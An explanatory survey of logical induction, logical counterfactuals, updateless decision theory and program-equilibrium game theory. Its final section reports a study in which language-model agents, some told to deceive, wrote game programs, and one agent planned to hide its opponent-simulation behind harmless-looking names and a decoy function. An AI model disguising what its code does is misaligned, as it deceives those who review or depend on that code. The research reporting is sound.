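Logical induction requires less than perfect consistency. Each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A theorem prover proves a few more sentences each day.

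Traders are programs that look at the day's prices and place orders. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an ordinary algorithm can meet this condition for any consistent theory the theorem prover works in.

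Several guarantees follow, each because a trader could otherwise make money forever. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could gain 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high, so every price must settle. If a fast program generates a series of theorems, the prices of later theorems approach $1 long before the prover reaches them, since a trader could buy any that were cheap and wait for the proofs. If no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows.

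The reasoner can also have accurate beliefs about itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents, so a high price would make it false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that prices for a series of such sentences approach exactly 50 cents. This works because traders must adjust their orders smoothly as the price changes. If they could all buy at 49 cents and all sell at 50, no price would balance the market.

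By Löb's theorem, PA cannot generally prove that whatever it proves is true. A logical inductor can trust its own later judgments in a probabilistic sense. If it is told that it will later assign a sentence a probability above 70%, it assigns the sentence at least about 70% now. It must be told the later probability only approximately, because exact knowledge would let it outguess its later self on self-referring sentences like the one above. It also learns to expect that a consistent theory will produce no contradiction within any computable number of steps, though its probability that PA is consistent never reaches 1.

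All these guarantees concern the long run. The reasoner may make any finite number of bad mistakes first, and nobody can compute in advance when they will end. It is also impossible to direct the algorithm to work on a particular question. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as an ideal for judging practical methods, much as Solomonoff induction is an ideal for prediction.

### Conditioning on one's own action

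An agent with a logical inductor can evaluate an action by calculating what it would expect if it learned that its program returns that action. In Newcomb's problem, suppose it assigns 60% probability to "my program one-boxes" and 59.4% to "my program one-boxes and the box is full". Dividing the second by the first gives a 99% chance that the box is full if it one-boxes. This calculation doesn't require the agent to suppose anything it knows to be impossible, or anyone to draw a graph of dependences for it. The method is EDT applied to logical facts, so the agent still pays the blackmailer in evidential blackmail.

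Conditioning on a logical statement works only while the agent is uncertain whether the statement is true. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could explain what would follow if the theorem were false, but after the proof in 1994, anything followed from that assumption. Before a logical inductor encounters such a proof, its conditional beliefs are probably sensible, but Garrabrant and colleagues cannot guarantee this.

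An action that the agent is almost sure not to take causes similar trouble, because the agent estimates its chance of success by dividing one tiny price by another. If the action has a probability of 0.1%, and "I take it and all goes well" has 0.09%, the estimated chance of success is 90%. An error of 0.04 percentage points in the second price could change that estimate to 50%. Traders gain little by correcting the error, because their profit is proportional to the probability of the action. If that probability halves every day, the total profit is finite. The inductor must rule out only unlimited profits, so the bad estimate can last forever.

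Even accurate conditional beliefs can mislead an agent, for example one that would go right only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. If going right is worth −10 and a strike lowers the payoff by 1,000, the agent values going right at −1,010 instead of −10.

### Random exploration

The usual remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random. If it goes right at random once in a hundred times and cosmic rays cause the same move once in a billion, almost all its moves to the right are harmless experiments, and its estimate is about −10.0001. Every action has a nonzero probability, and the agent gets repeated evidence about each one.

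*An environment for studying counterfactuals* points out that learning from random exploration fails when a predictor can't tell when the agent will explore. Suppose an agent plans to take both of Newcomb's boxes but one-boxes at random once in a hundred times. The predictor foresees only the plan, so the opaque box is always empty, and the agent learns that one-boxing pays nothing. If the agent plans to one-box instead, the box is always full, and it gets $1,001,000 whenever it randomly takes both. Either way, the agent finds that taking both boxes pays more.

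The agent could decide early in its reasoning whether to explore, since a predictor can follow that stage more easily. But by the time the agent acts, it will know whether this is an exploratory round. If it isn't, some actions again have probability zero. The agent can keep usable estimates by ignoring that knowledge, but then it also ignores everything else it has observed.

Exploration is also risky. If an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of pressing each available button at every decision, and one button is disastrous, it has a 63% chance of pressing that button within a thousand decisions. Abram Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* therefore favours experiments only where the agent expects the information to be worth the risk.

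A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* called exploration "a hack", arguing that an agent that hasn't finished thinking might still find a good argument for any option, and that this uncertainty should make exploration unnecessary. Another asked why, in that case, algorithms for playing slot machines with unknown odds all explore. The reply was that a gambler who tries a machine learns something useful for later plays, whereas an agent facing a single decision would explore only to avoid dividing by zero.

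### A bet against the agent's own counterfactuals

CDT avoids dividing by zero because it doesn't use conditional probabilities to evaluate actions. But Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional one, and the agent gives that action nonzero probability, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets that loses the agent money whatever it does.

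In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a CDT agent that thinks it has a 10% chance of one-boxing also gives the opaque box a 10% chance of being full. Its counterfactual expectation for one-boxing is 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, but its conditional expectation is $1,000,000. Before the agent decides, a bookmaker offers it a ticket that counts only if it one-boxes. The ticket then pays (winnings − $100,000) / 1,000, so the agent receives $900 if the box is full and owes $100 if it is empty.

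| | What the ticket is worth to the agent | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| **Before deciding** | 0.1 × $900 = $90 | Buys it for $20 |
| **Considering one-boxing** | 0.1 × $900 − 0.9 × $100 = $0 | Sells it back for $10 |
| **Considering two-boxing** | $0, since the ticket is void | Sells it back for $10 |

The agent loses $10 either way, and the bookmaker needs to know only the agent's expectations and probabilities. The loss can't exceed the agent's initial valuation of the ticket, which is $90 here. This limit shrinks with the probability of the action, as Demski notes in the earlier *Dutch-Booking CDT*. If the action had a one in a million chance, the same ticket would be worth a tenth of a cent to the agent.

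*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a related result. It describes a single choice in which an agent that follows CDT loses money on average, then extends it to a sequence of choices in which the agent is certain to lose money.

A causal decision theorist could object that a CDT agent knows it will two-box, so it gives one-boxing zero probability and won't buy the ticket. Demski grants this, but replies that real agents are seldom certain what they will do, and that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to an agent in doubt. Another objection is that buying the ticket might change what the agent later does. Making the bet small reduces that worry, but Demski concedes that this answer isn't completely convincing. The argument also assumes that the agent treats bets made before the decision as ordinary bets on its behaviour,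 but evaluates bets made during the decision causally. A defender of CDT has to dispute this switch, because the rest of the example is simple arithmetic.

### Why Demski keeps two concepts

Demski keeps counterfactuals, although the natural conclusion is to replace them with conditional probabilities. His reason is the Troll Bridge problem, in which an agent that uses only conditional probabilities proves that crossing would be a disaster and stays off a safe bridge. He wants counterfactual and conditional expectations to agree in every real situation without one being defined by the other.

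No bookmaker can exploit an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations for crossing are both 10. The proof supposes that crossing provably leads to −10. Under that supposition, the conditional expectation must fall to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. If it does, the agent still crosses because it expects to gain, the troll leaves it alone, and the agent gets 10. The proof therefore fails, because it requires crossing to lead to −10 under the supposition. Since there is then no actual proof that crossing leads to −10, the conditional expectation stays at 10, equal to the counterfactual one.

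This is a plan, and Demski hasn't built a theory in which learning makes the two expectations agree. Newcomb's problem shows the difficulty. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that its choice can't affect what is in the box. It one-boxes as an experiment and finds $1,000,000. It can conclude that two-boxing would have paid $1,001,000, and since it didn't two-box, no observation will ever correct this conclusion. A trader who bet that two-boxing would have paid $1,000 loses money despite being right.

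A conditional bet avoids this because the bookmaker refunds the stake if the condition isn't met. But ordinary conditional probabilities change in response to proofs about an action's consequences, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. Demski suggests looking for a refundable bet whose price doesn't automatically change with such proofs. This would mean giving up the standard definition of conditional probability as one probability divided by another, even when the divisor isn't zero.

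### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, who helped develop logical induction, proposes doing without counterlogicals. In her example, a robot learns that its source code is A and chooses X, but feels that it could have chosen Y.

One of her alternatives is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While deciding, the robot can use material implication, where "if I do Y, then Q" means only "either I don't do Y, or Q". It picks the action with the best result it can establish. In the five-and-ten problem, spurious counterfactuals can then make the robot take the $5, as they do for a proof-searching agent. The robot needs the chicken rule to prevent this, which brings back the Troll Bridge problem. An observer who has already run the robot's code also can't use these implications to judge whether it chose well. The observer knows which note the robot takes, so any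 implication that starts "if the robot takes the other note" is true.

Taylor came to prefer letting the source code depend on the policy. If the robot had taken Y when shown its code, that code would have been a different program, B, and the robot would have seen B. Its programmers would have written B, so supposing a different action also means supposing a different past. In the five-and-ten problem, a robot that supposes it takes the $10 note also supposes that its code isn't program A. A proof that A takes the $5 note therefore no longer applies, and the $10 note is still worth $10.

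Demski tested this on a repeated version of the problem. An agent has long experience that going left pays 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite that experience. Such code might be most likely to exist in a very unusual world where going right pays 100. The agent would then go right, even though its actual situation gives it no reason to. Taylor answered that it is even stranger to suppose that a program which always picks the best option picks a worse one, so if someone goes right, we should infer that they aren't that kind of program. She agreed that the strange worlds could be a problem, compared the case to the smoking lesion, and said the theory was not yet worked out. Her proposal avoids contradictions, but an agent using it needs some way to keep the imagined world close to the real one, which counterlogicals were meant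 to provide.

### Which logical facts to learn from

An agent with good estimates of what follows from each action must still decide which of the things it has learned to use. In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. But once you know that the coin landed heads, paying only loses you $10, so CDT and EDT recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying.

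Omega could instead use the trillionth digit of pi, asking for money if the digit is even and, if it is odd, rewarding agents that would have paid. To an agent that hasn't calculated the digit, the policy of paying is again worth $45. (The agent can choose the digit's position at random before hearing about the game, to be sure that Omega didn't deliberately pick an even digit.) If the agent calculates that the digit is even and acts on the result, it refuses to pay. Judged by its earlier beliefs, it would have done better to skip the calculation or ignore the result. But an agent that refuses to use mathematics will do badly at almost everything else.

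Sticking to earlier beliefs also works only if those beliefs were reasonable. Paying is the better policy if the probability of being asked is below 10/11, or about 91%. But a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. If it began at 95% for "even" and stuck to that, it would always refuse to pay, however well it later understood pi.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) sharpens the conflict by having Omega return every week and rely on the same coin toss. Omega now asks for $100 and would have paid $10,000. After a hundred weeks, an agent that follows UDT has paid $10,000 and will never stop paying. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, the agent keeps paying for the sake of a world it has long known to be impossible.

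A broad prior can lead UDT to the opposite mistake. Suppose an agent initially gives a 50% chance to living on Earth, where it will meet Omega's $10 mugging, and 50% to living among lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse such offers. If the lizards' reward is $1,000, a policy of refusing has an expected value of $500 and a policy of paying has an expected value of $22.50. The agent therefore refuses Omega on Earth, even after it has seen that there are no lizards. The standard claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes a prior that excludes possibilities like the lizards. But an agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior, which will usually include many of them.

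### Soto's case against relying on updatelessness

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on UDT for logical inductors, argues against the hope that superintelligent agents will avoid conflict by being updateless. In the game of Chicken, each player can be aggressive or yield, and the result is disastrous if both are aggressive. A player who watches the other before choosing will yield to aggression, and an opponent who knows this will be aggressive. Even thinking about what the opponent might do can lead a player to yield in this way. So each player is under pressure to commit early, before learning too much.

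Suppose an agent gets 1 for being aggressive against an agent that yields, −1 for yielding to aggression, 0 if both yield and −10 if both are aggressive. An agent will prefer committing to aggression over yielding if it thinks the other will yield with a probability above 90%. If two agents both start at 95%, both will commit and get −10 each, though a little more thought might have shown them that they were alike.

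Soto argues that if an agent learns everything and then decides which facts to act on, opponents can exploit any way in which that decision depends on what it has learned. If the decision doesn't depend on this, the agent is simply being updateless, with all the risks of relying on its early beliefs. Superintelligences could coordinate easily if they all settled on the same high degree of updatelessness, but he thinks it more likely than not that they won't.

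One critic of this view replied that a properly updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since learning something cannot make it abandon a good policy. That is true once the agent has chosen a policy that covers every case, but Soto's objection concerns agents with limited time, which must start committing before they have worked out what their policy should be.

### Open-minded updatelessness

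In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose a middle course for agents that have never thought of some relevant possibilities. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its prior to include it and uses the new prior to reconsider its commitments. It still doesn't update on which possibility turned out to be true. If it discovered that Omega exists, it would work out what policy it should have had, but it would still pay after learning that the coin landed heads.

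Demski's defence allows more learning than this. He considers requiring an agent to take account of every observation eventually, though perhaps long after making it. If the delay were ten weeks, the agent would pay Omega for ten weeks and then stop. It would also pay in a series of muggings that each used a new coin. Demski doesn't insist on the requirement, and uses it mainly to show how easily UDT can fail to learn.

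He also states the main objection, which is that an agent that starts to update loses expected value by its own prior, because UDT departs from what would be best on Earth only when it gains more somewhere else. Demski replies that the prior may be bad and that the agent can know this. Alice may trust Bob's beliefs over her own without knowing what they are. Similarly, suppose designers want an AI to use humanity's prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates. They would want the AI to find out which is right and use it, rather than follow a fixed average of the two forever. One commenter still thought it fine for UDT to keep paying Omega. On that view, the real problem is the philosophical question of what a prior should contain.

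*Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski's concrete proposal, divides the prior into hypotheses and treats the choice of policy as a bargain between them. If the bargain fails, the agent updates in the normal way. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest product of gains over that fallback. For example, a policy that gains 10 under each of two hypotheses (product 100) beats one that gains 30 under one and 1 under the other (product 30), although the second has the larger total. This limits the influence of a hypothesis with enormous stakes. However, the result depends on how one divides the prior. If "the coin landed heads" is a separate hypothesis, paying Omega can only be a loss under it, so no bargain that includes paying would benefit it.

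### When an agent keeps its decision rule

The claim that updating loses value suggests that any agent that updates would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that even UDT would choose not to modify itself. The following year, Demski and colleagues gave some in *Understanding Trust*, presenting them as preliminary sketches.

UDT 1.0 chooses only its response to the current observation, conditioning on "my policy responds to this observation with this action". The later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a whole policy at once. Suppose an agent must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and is told each time which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. UDT 1.1 picks green twice, but UDT 1.0 picks red if it thinks the other attempt has less than a one in three chance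 of being green.

For UDT 1.1, the theorem's main assumption is that a policy's value depends only on its outward behaviour. For example, a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron must do no better than one that pretends to and then acts as the rewired robot would. Every policy that involves self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is a weak kind of trust, because the agent chooses its whole policy in one enormous calculation and never has to rely on a decision it can't foresee.

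UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately, so a theorem about it says more. A simple version assumes that whenever a policy is at least as good as the agent's own overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good when considered alone. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, since it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. Their main result replaces it with five assumptions:

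1. Each self-modification changes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force further modifications.
2. Making the modification is worth as much as pretending to make it and giving the new response anyway.
3. The agent expects its method of choosing to do at least as well as the best specific pair of responses.
4. The agent is certain that the response which looks best alone also belongs to the best pair.
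5. The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose.

The second assumption implies that a modification is worth no more than the best pair of responses. The other assumptions imply that the agent expects to do at least that well by leaving the other decision to its own rule, so it has no reason to make the modification.

Demski and colleagues say that the first assumption is severe and the third too strong. The third is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also assumes that the agent has probabilities about its own expected values. The theorem therefore applies to an idealized agent and not to a logical inductor, whose early prices are arbitrary.

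They use a mugging with a biased coin to describe how they would like UDT to handle what an agent learns by thinking. Every bias is equally likely, and Omega first shows you some practice tosses. If Omega bases the reward only on what you would do after seeing those tosses, you should learn from them. After eight heads in eight tosses, the chance of another is 9/10, which is below the cutoff of 10/11, so you should pay. After ten heads in ten tosses, it is 11/12, which is above the cutoff, so you should refuse. If Omega instead bases the reward on how often you would pay across all the practice tosses you might have seen, you should pay regardless of which tosses you saw. UDT 1.1 gets both cases right, and learns from the tosses exactly when Omega's reasoning takes them into account.

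An agent that learns by calculating has no list of possible observations to apply this rule to. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire set of beliefs as the observation, but a sentence describing all of a logical inductor's prices is much longer than any sentence the inductor has priced. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that extends its prices to such sentences. Demski and colleagues conjecture that with a few more consistency conditions, this inductor could support a version of UDT 1.0 that keeps its own decision rule.

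## Games between programs that read or run each other

Omega follows a fixed rule, so an agent facing Omega only has to work out the rule's consequences. Two agents that predict each other are harder to analyze, because neither can finish its forecast without knowing the other's. Game theorists study a simplified version of this problem in which the players exchange source code before acting.

### Program equilibrium

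In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the source code of the others and returns an action, and the actions determine the payoffs. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could raise its expected payoff by changing only its own program. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea under this name in 2004.

In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used by Soares and Fallenstein, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, as in the ordinary game. So are two copies of CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's text is identical to its own. Both copies get 2, and a player who switched to any other program would face a defector and get at most 1.

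Tennenholtz proved, more generally, that any average payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, perhaps at random, are the payoffs of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to (here, 1). These payoffs can be unequal. In one such equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, so their average payoffs are 1.2 and 2.4 respectively.

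Cooperation in these games does not require FDT. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, a CDT agent defects because its act has no effect on its twin's. When agents submit programs that read each other, an agent's choice of program affects what the other program does. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a CDT agent can then cooperate by submitting a conditional program such as CliqueBot. CDT and FDT disagree again when an agent must act without first having a chance to submit a program.

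### Comparing texts and searching for proofs

CliqueBot is very fragile. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine someone in a different community writing a slightly different version of it. The two versions defect against each other, even though both programmers had the same idea.

Whatever the wording of its opponent's code, FairBot searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

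Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. If PA proves the sentence "both programs cooperate", then each program's search succeeds and both cooperate, so the sentence is true. PA can prove this implication from the two programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence itself, and both searches succeed. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for two FairBots written in different languages.

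This FairBot can't run on a real computer, because its search never ends when no proof exists. In 2019 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose the proof system can show that, for all large enough k, a statement about the number k is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then for all large enough k, the statement has such a proof.

In 2022, Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell applied Critch's theorem to DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a version of FairBot that defects if it finds no proof of up to k symbols that its opponent cooperates. Two DupocBots cooperate once k is large enough, even though this seems to require a proof that one proves that the other proves, and so on without end. Because the proof search is bounded, the result covers programs that always finish and need no halting oracle.

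But the theorem gives no value for "large enough", and the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls the search computationally impractical and determines what such programs do by proving theorems about them. Cooper and colleagues add that if the opponent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

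### Surprises among proof-based programs

Even people who can read these programs misjudge them. Two CupodBots ("cooperate unless proof of defection") with a large enough limit defect against each other, although CupodBot looks more generous than DupocBot. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Critch's theorem such a proof exists.

Critch, Dennis and Russell left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues settle it with a symmetry argument. Their proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" as interchangeable labels, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other. The outcome must therefore stay the same when we swap both the labels and the players, which is possible only if the two programs act differently. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects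 and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

Another program, DIMCID, defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, you defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell wrote that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every opponent. Finding the proof makes DIMCID defect, so the "if" part of the sentence is false and the sentence is therefore true. This is the spurious counterfactual of the five-and-ten problem in a two-player game.

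FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3. PrudentBot, which Mihály Bárász and colleagues described in 2014, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector. This second proof can be long, because it may have to show that another proof search fails. Whether two PrudentBots with the same limit on proof length cooperate depends on an unsolved question about how many symbols a system needs to prove that it contains no short contradiction. Duclaux and colleagues therefore report both possible outcomes.

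They had a computer check all these results in the language Lean. The formalization is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it in about two months.

### Running the opponent

A program could also run its opponent and copy the opponent's action. This requires no proofs and works on code that nobody understands. But if the opponent does the same, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever returns an action.

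Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 fix is a program that cooperates with a small probability e without running the opponent, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs play each other, each nested run has a chance e of being the last, so the process ends with probability 1. With e = 0.1, it takes nine nested runs on average. The innermost program cooperates, every program above it copies that, and both players get 2.

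A program that always defects gets 3 when its opponent cooperates outright, which happens with probability e, and 1 when its opponent runs it and copies it. Its average is 3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e, which is less than the 2 it would get by always cooperating if e is below 0.5. Defecting only some of the time is also worse than always cooperating in that case. If a program defects with probability q, its own defections add q to its average, but its opponent defects with probability (1 − e)q, and each of those defections lowers the program's payoff by 2. Its average is therefore 2 − q(1 − 2e), which falls as q rises when e is below 0.5.

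The table compares the three approaches by what each program earns, with e = 0.1 and with enough proof length for FairBot.

| | Exact copy | Reworded copy | Constant cooperator | Constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Oesterheld's program** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

The simplicity of Oesterheld's program has a small downside, because a defector exploits it one time in ten. The program also depends on the opponent behaving the same way in the simulation as in the real game. An opponent that could tell the two apart would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

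### Why three players break the scheme

With three players, each program has two others to run. If e is 0.1, the first program starts 1.8 runs on average, those start 3.24 more, and the number keeps growing. Cooper and colleagues show that the process ends with probability at most e/(1 − e), which is about 11% here. A larger e would end it but would leave more defections unpunished.

Programs can sometimes sustain cooperation by running just one other player, picked at random. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to everyone, including itself, and each defector keeps 2. Each program cooperates outright with probability e, and otherwise runs one of the other two and copies its move. If one player instead always defects, each of the others defects with probability (1 − e)/(1 + e), because it may copy the defector directly or copy someone who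 did. The defector gains 1 and loses, on average, twice that probability, so cooperation is stable as long as e is at most 1/3.

This fails when the players must punish a particular offender. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each defect, and player 1 can punish only by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. If player 1 runs player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing a defection it saw when it ran player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish.

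Cooper and colleagues' solution gives each program a random, usually small number. A program whose number is 0 acts at once. Any other program simulates all the players, including itself, with each smaller number, then responds to the whole history. The numbers fall at each level of simulation, so the process ends. It resembles a repeated game simulated before a single real move, and player 1 can see who defected first. The number of simulations still grows very quickly, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores earlier results finishes in a reasonable time.

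If the players share a source of random numbers, these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. This result nearly matches Tennenholtz's theorem, and it doesn't depend on how each program's code is written.

Without shared randomness, the result is weaker. Suppose three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. A lone defector takes 14 and leaves the others nothing, unless both of the others hire lawyers, who enforce a split of 9 each. A pirate's program can defect only when its own random number is high, and the others' programs detect this only if their numbers are higher. Deterring every pirate would usually require each one's number to exceed the others', which is impossible. Cooper and colleagues prove that, given a mild condition about halting, no programs that merely run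 one another can keep all three pirates cooperating. Exactly which outcomes such programs can sustain is still an open question.

### How a perfect predictor can lose

The ability to read or run the opponent helped both sides in all these games, but it can also be a handicap. In Slepnev's number game, both players get nothing if their numbers add up to more than 10. The human writes 9, and the agent, which predicts this perfectly, writes 1.

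The agent loses because it always gives the best available reply. A human who knows that the agent will answer any number h with 10 − h can choose the split, and will write 9 to take almost everything. (Writing 10 would be risky, because the agent would get nothing whatever it wrote and so might not write 0.) Because the agent predicts the human's number, its own depends on it, as if the human had moved first. Against someone who couldn't predict, writing 9 would be a gamble, since two players who both write 9 get nothing.

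An agent that chose its policy in advance could always write 5. A human who knew this would usually also write 5, but if the human wrote 9 regardless, the agent would miss out on the dollar it could have earned by writing 1. If a fraction f of people would adjust, the firm policy earns 5f dollars on average and the accommodating one earns 1, so the firm policy is better when f is above 1/5. The human faces a similar gamble if the agent could be either firm or accommodating. Writing 5 earns 5 dollars in both cases, while writing 9 earns 9 only if the agent accommodates, so writing 9 is better when the human thinks the agent is more than about 56% likely to accommodate.

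### Races to commit

Each side therefore wants to fix its demand before learning the other's, and wants the other side to know it has. Researchers call this a commitment race. If both sides commit to 9, both lose out.

*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, everyone prefers the same alternative and needs only a way to reach it, which conditional programs provide. In a bargaining problem, several outcomes are better than conflict, but the parties want different ones. Tennenholtz's theorem shows that lopsided deals can be program equilibria as well as the fair one, so program equilibrium doesn't determine which deal the parties will reach.

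According to the essay, capable agents may enter such races even though conflict leaves everyone worse off than some available deal, because a gamble can be worth taking even if it sometimes ends badly. An agent that is confident the other will yield, or that doesn't much mind conflict, may commit to an extreme demand without making a mistake by its own standards.

Another proposal is to commit to a fair demand and to refuse unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. In the number game, the agent could accept a 9 slightly less than five times in nine, so that the human would expect less than the $5 available from a fair split. This would work against a human who chose a number in response to the agent's policy. According to the essay, though, the other side may deliberately avoid responding to that policy, for the same reason that the agent doesn't give in to the other side's demands.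 An agent also can't assume that its opponent reasons as it does, because two agents may both accept FDT and still model the bargain differently or begin with different expectations about whom they will meet.

Yudkowsky has suggested a way to limit the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side starts with the deal it considers fair, then lists deals that are progressively worse for both, giving up more itself than the other side loses. If the fair deal is worth 100 to each, the next might be worth 98 to the side making the offer and 99 to the other, then 96 and 98. Unless their views of fairness are very far apart, the two lists meet at a deal that is better than no agreement, and neither side gains by starting from a greedier position.

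But both sides must first agree to use the procedure. In the essay's example, a misaligned AI called Clippy expects a friendly AI to back down if they don't use it. Clippy declines because it fears that the friendly AI will ask for more once the worst conflict is ruled out. The friendly AI could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if Clippy had refused, which is harder to verify than an ordinary promise.

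Updatelessness doesn't remove the problem either. It can stop an agent from making a commitment it would have rejected after a little more thought, but two updateless agents that ignore each other's demands still face the game of Chicken that Soto described.

According to the essay, smart agents will probably still avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more kinds of opponents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. It criticizes overconfidence because agents may face high-stakes bargains long before they are wise enough to handle them, and a race gives them a reason not to wait.

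### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people wrote nearly all the programs in this literature. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could play. They first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% after a tool replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that use randomness. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are best taken as a minimum.

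In the main experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code while running. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds each, and after every match they saw each other's code and rewrote their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the experiment ten times. They told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to the other player.

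Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured exploitation by average payoffs. The deceptive agents and the plain score-maximizers moderately exploited the cooperative ones, and the deceptive agents didn't do substantially better than their opponents. In a model where higher-scoring types become more common, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the starting mix. Plain score-maximizers always took over in the Coin Game.

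Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured cooperation most clearly in a separate test with DeepSeek-V3. They asked pairs of agents to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, without letting the agents coordinate. Over ten games of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated the round before. So independently written programs can avoid CliqueBot's fragility. But the instructions recommended cooperating at first and falling back on strategies such as tit-for-tat, so the rate reflects how well the model followed instructions more than any inclination to cooperate.

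The main experiment is also weaker evidence about program equilibrium than it may seem. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match. In later matches they did so much less and mostly reacted to past moves, as players do in any repeated game.

Readable source code can still mislead an opponent. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to simulate its opponent's next move while presenting its program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". It planned to use harmless-looking function names and add a decoy function that did nothing. The finished program kept the names but left out the decoy. The opponent had the complete source code but would have had to analyze it to learn what the program did.

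### Agents that can only guess at each other

Most agents will know less about each other than these programs do, so the proofs about CliqueBot and FairBot don't carry over to them. But defection can still fail for the same reason, which is that it changes what the opponent does. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that tries to match your move must guess it correctly more than 75% of the time for you to do better on average by cooperating. This is the same as Lewis's threshold.

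Duclaux and colleagues study programs with partial knowledge of their opponents. Each program receives a signal that gives only a probability distribution over which of eight known programs it is facing. It cooperates if it assigns a high enough total probability to the programs it would cooperate with if it recognized them. "Transparency" is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. When programs require 80% confidence and the signal reflects how opponents behave, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation becomes possible, and every simulated population reaches it. The threshold is 0.14 when programs require 50% confidence, and complete transparency when they require certainty.

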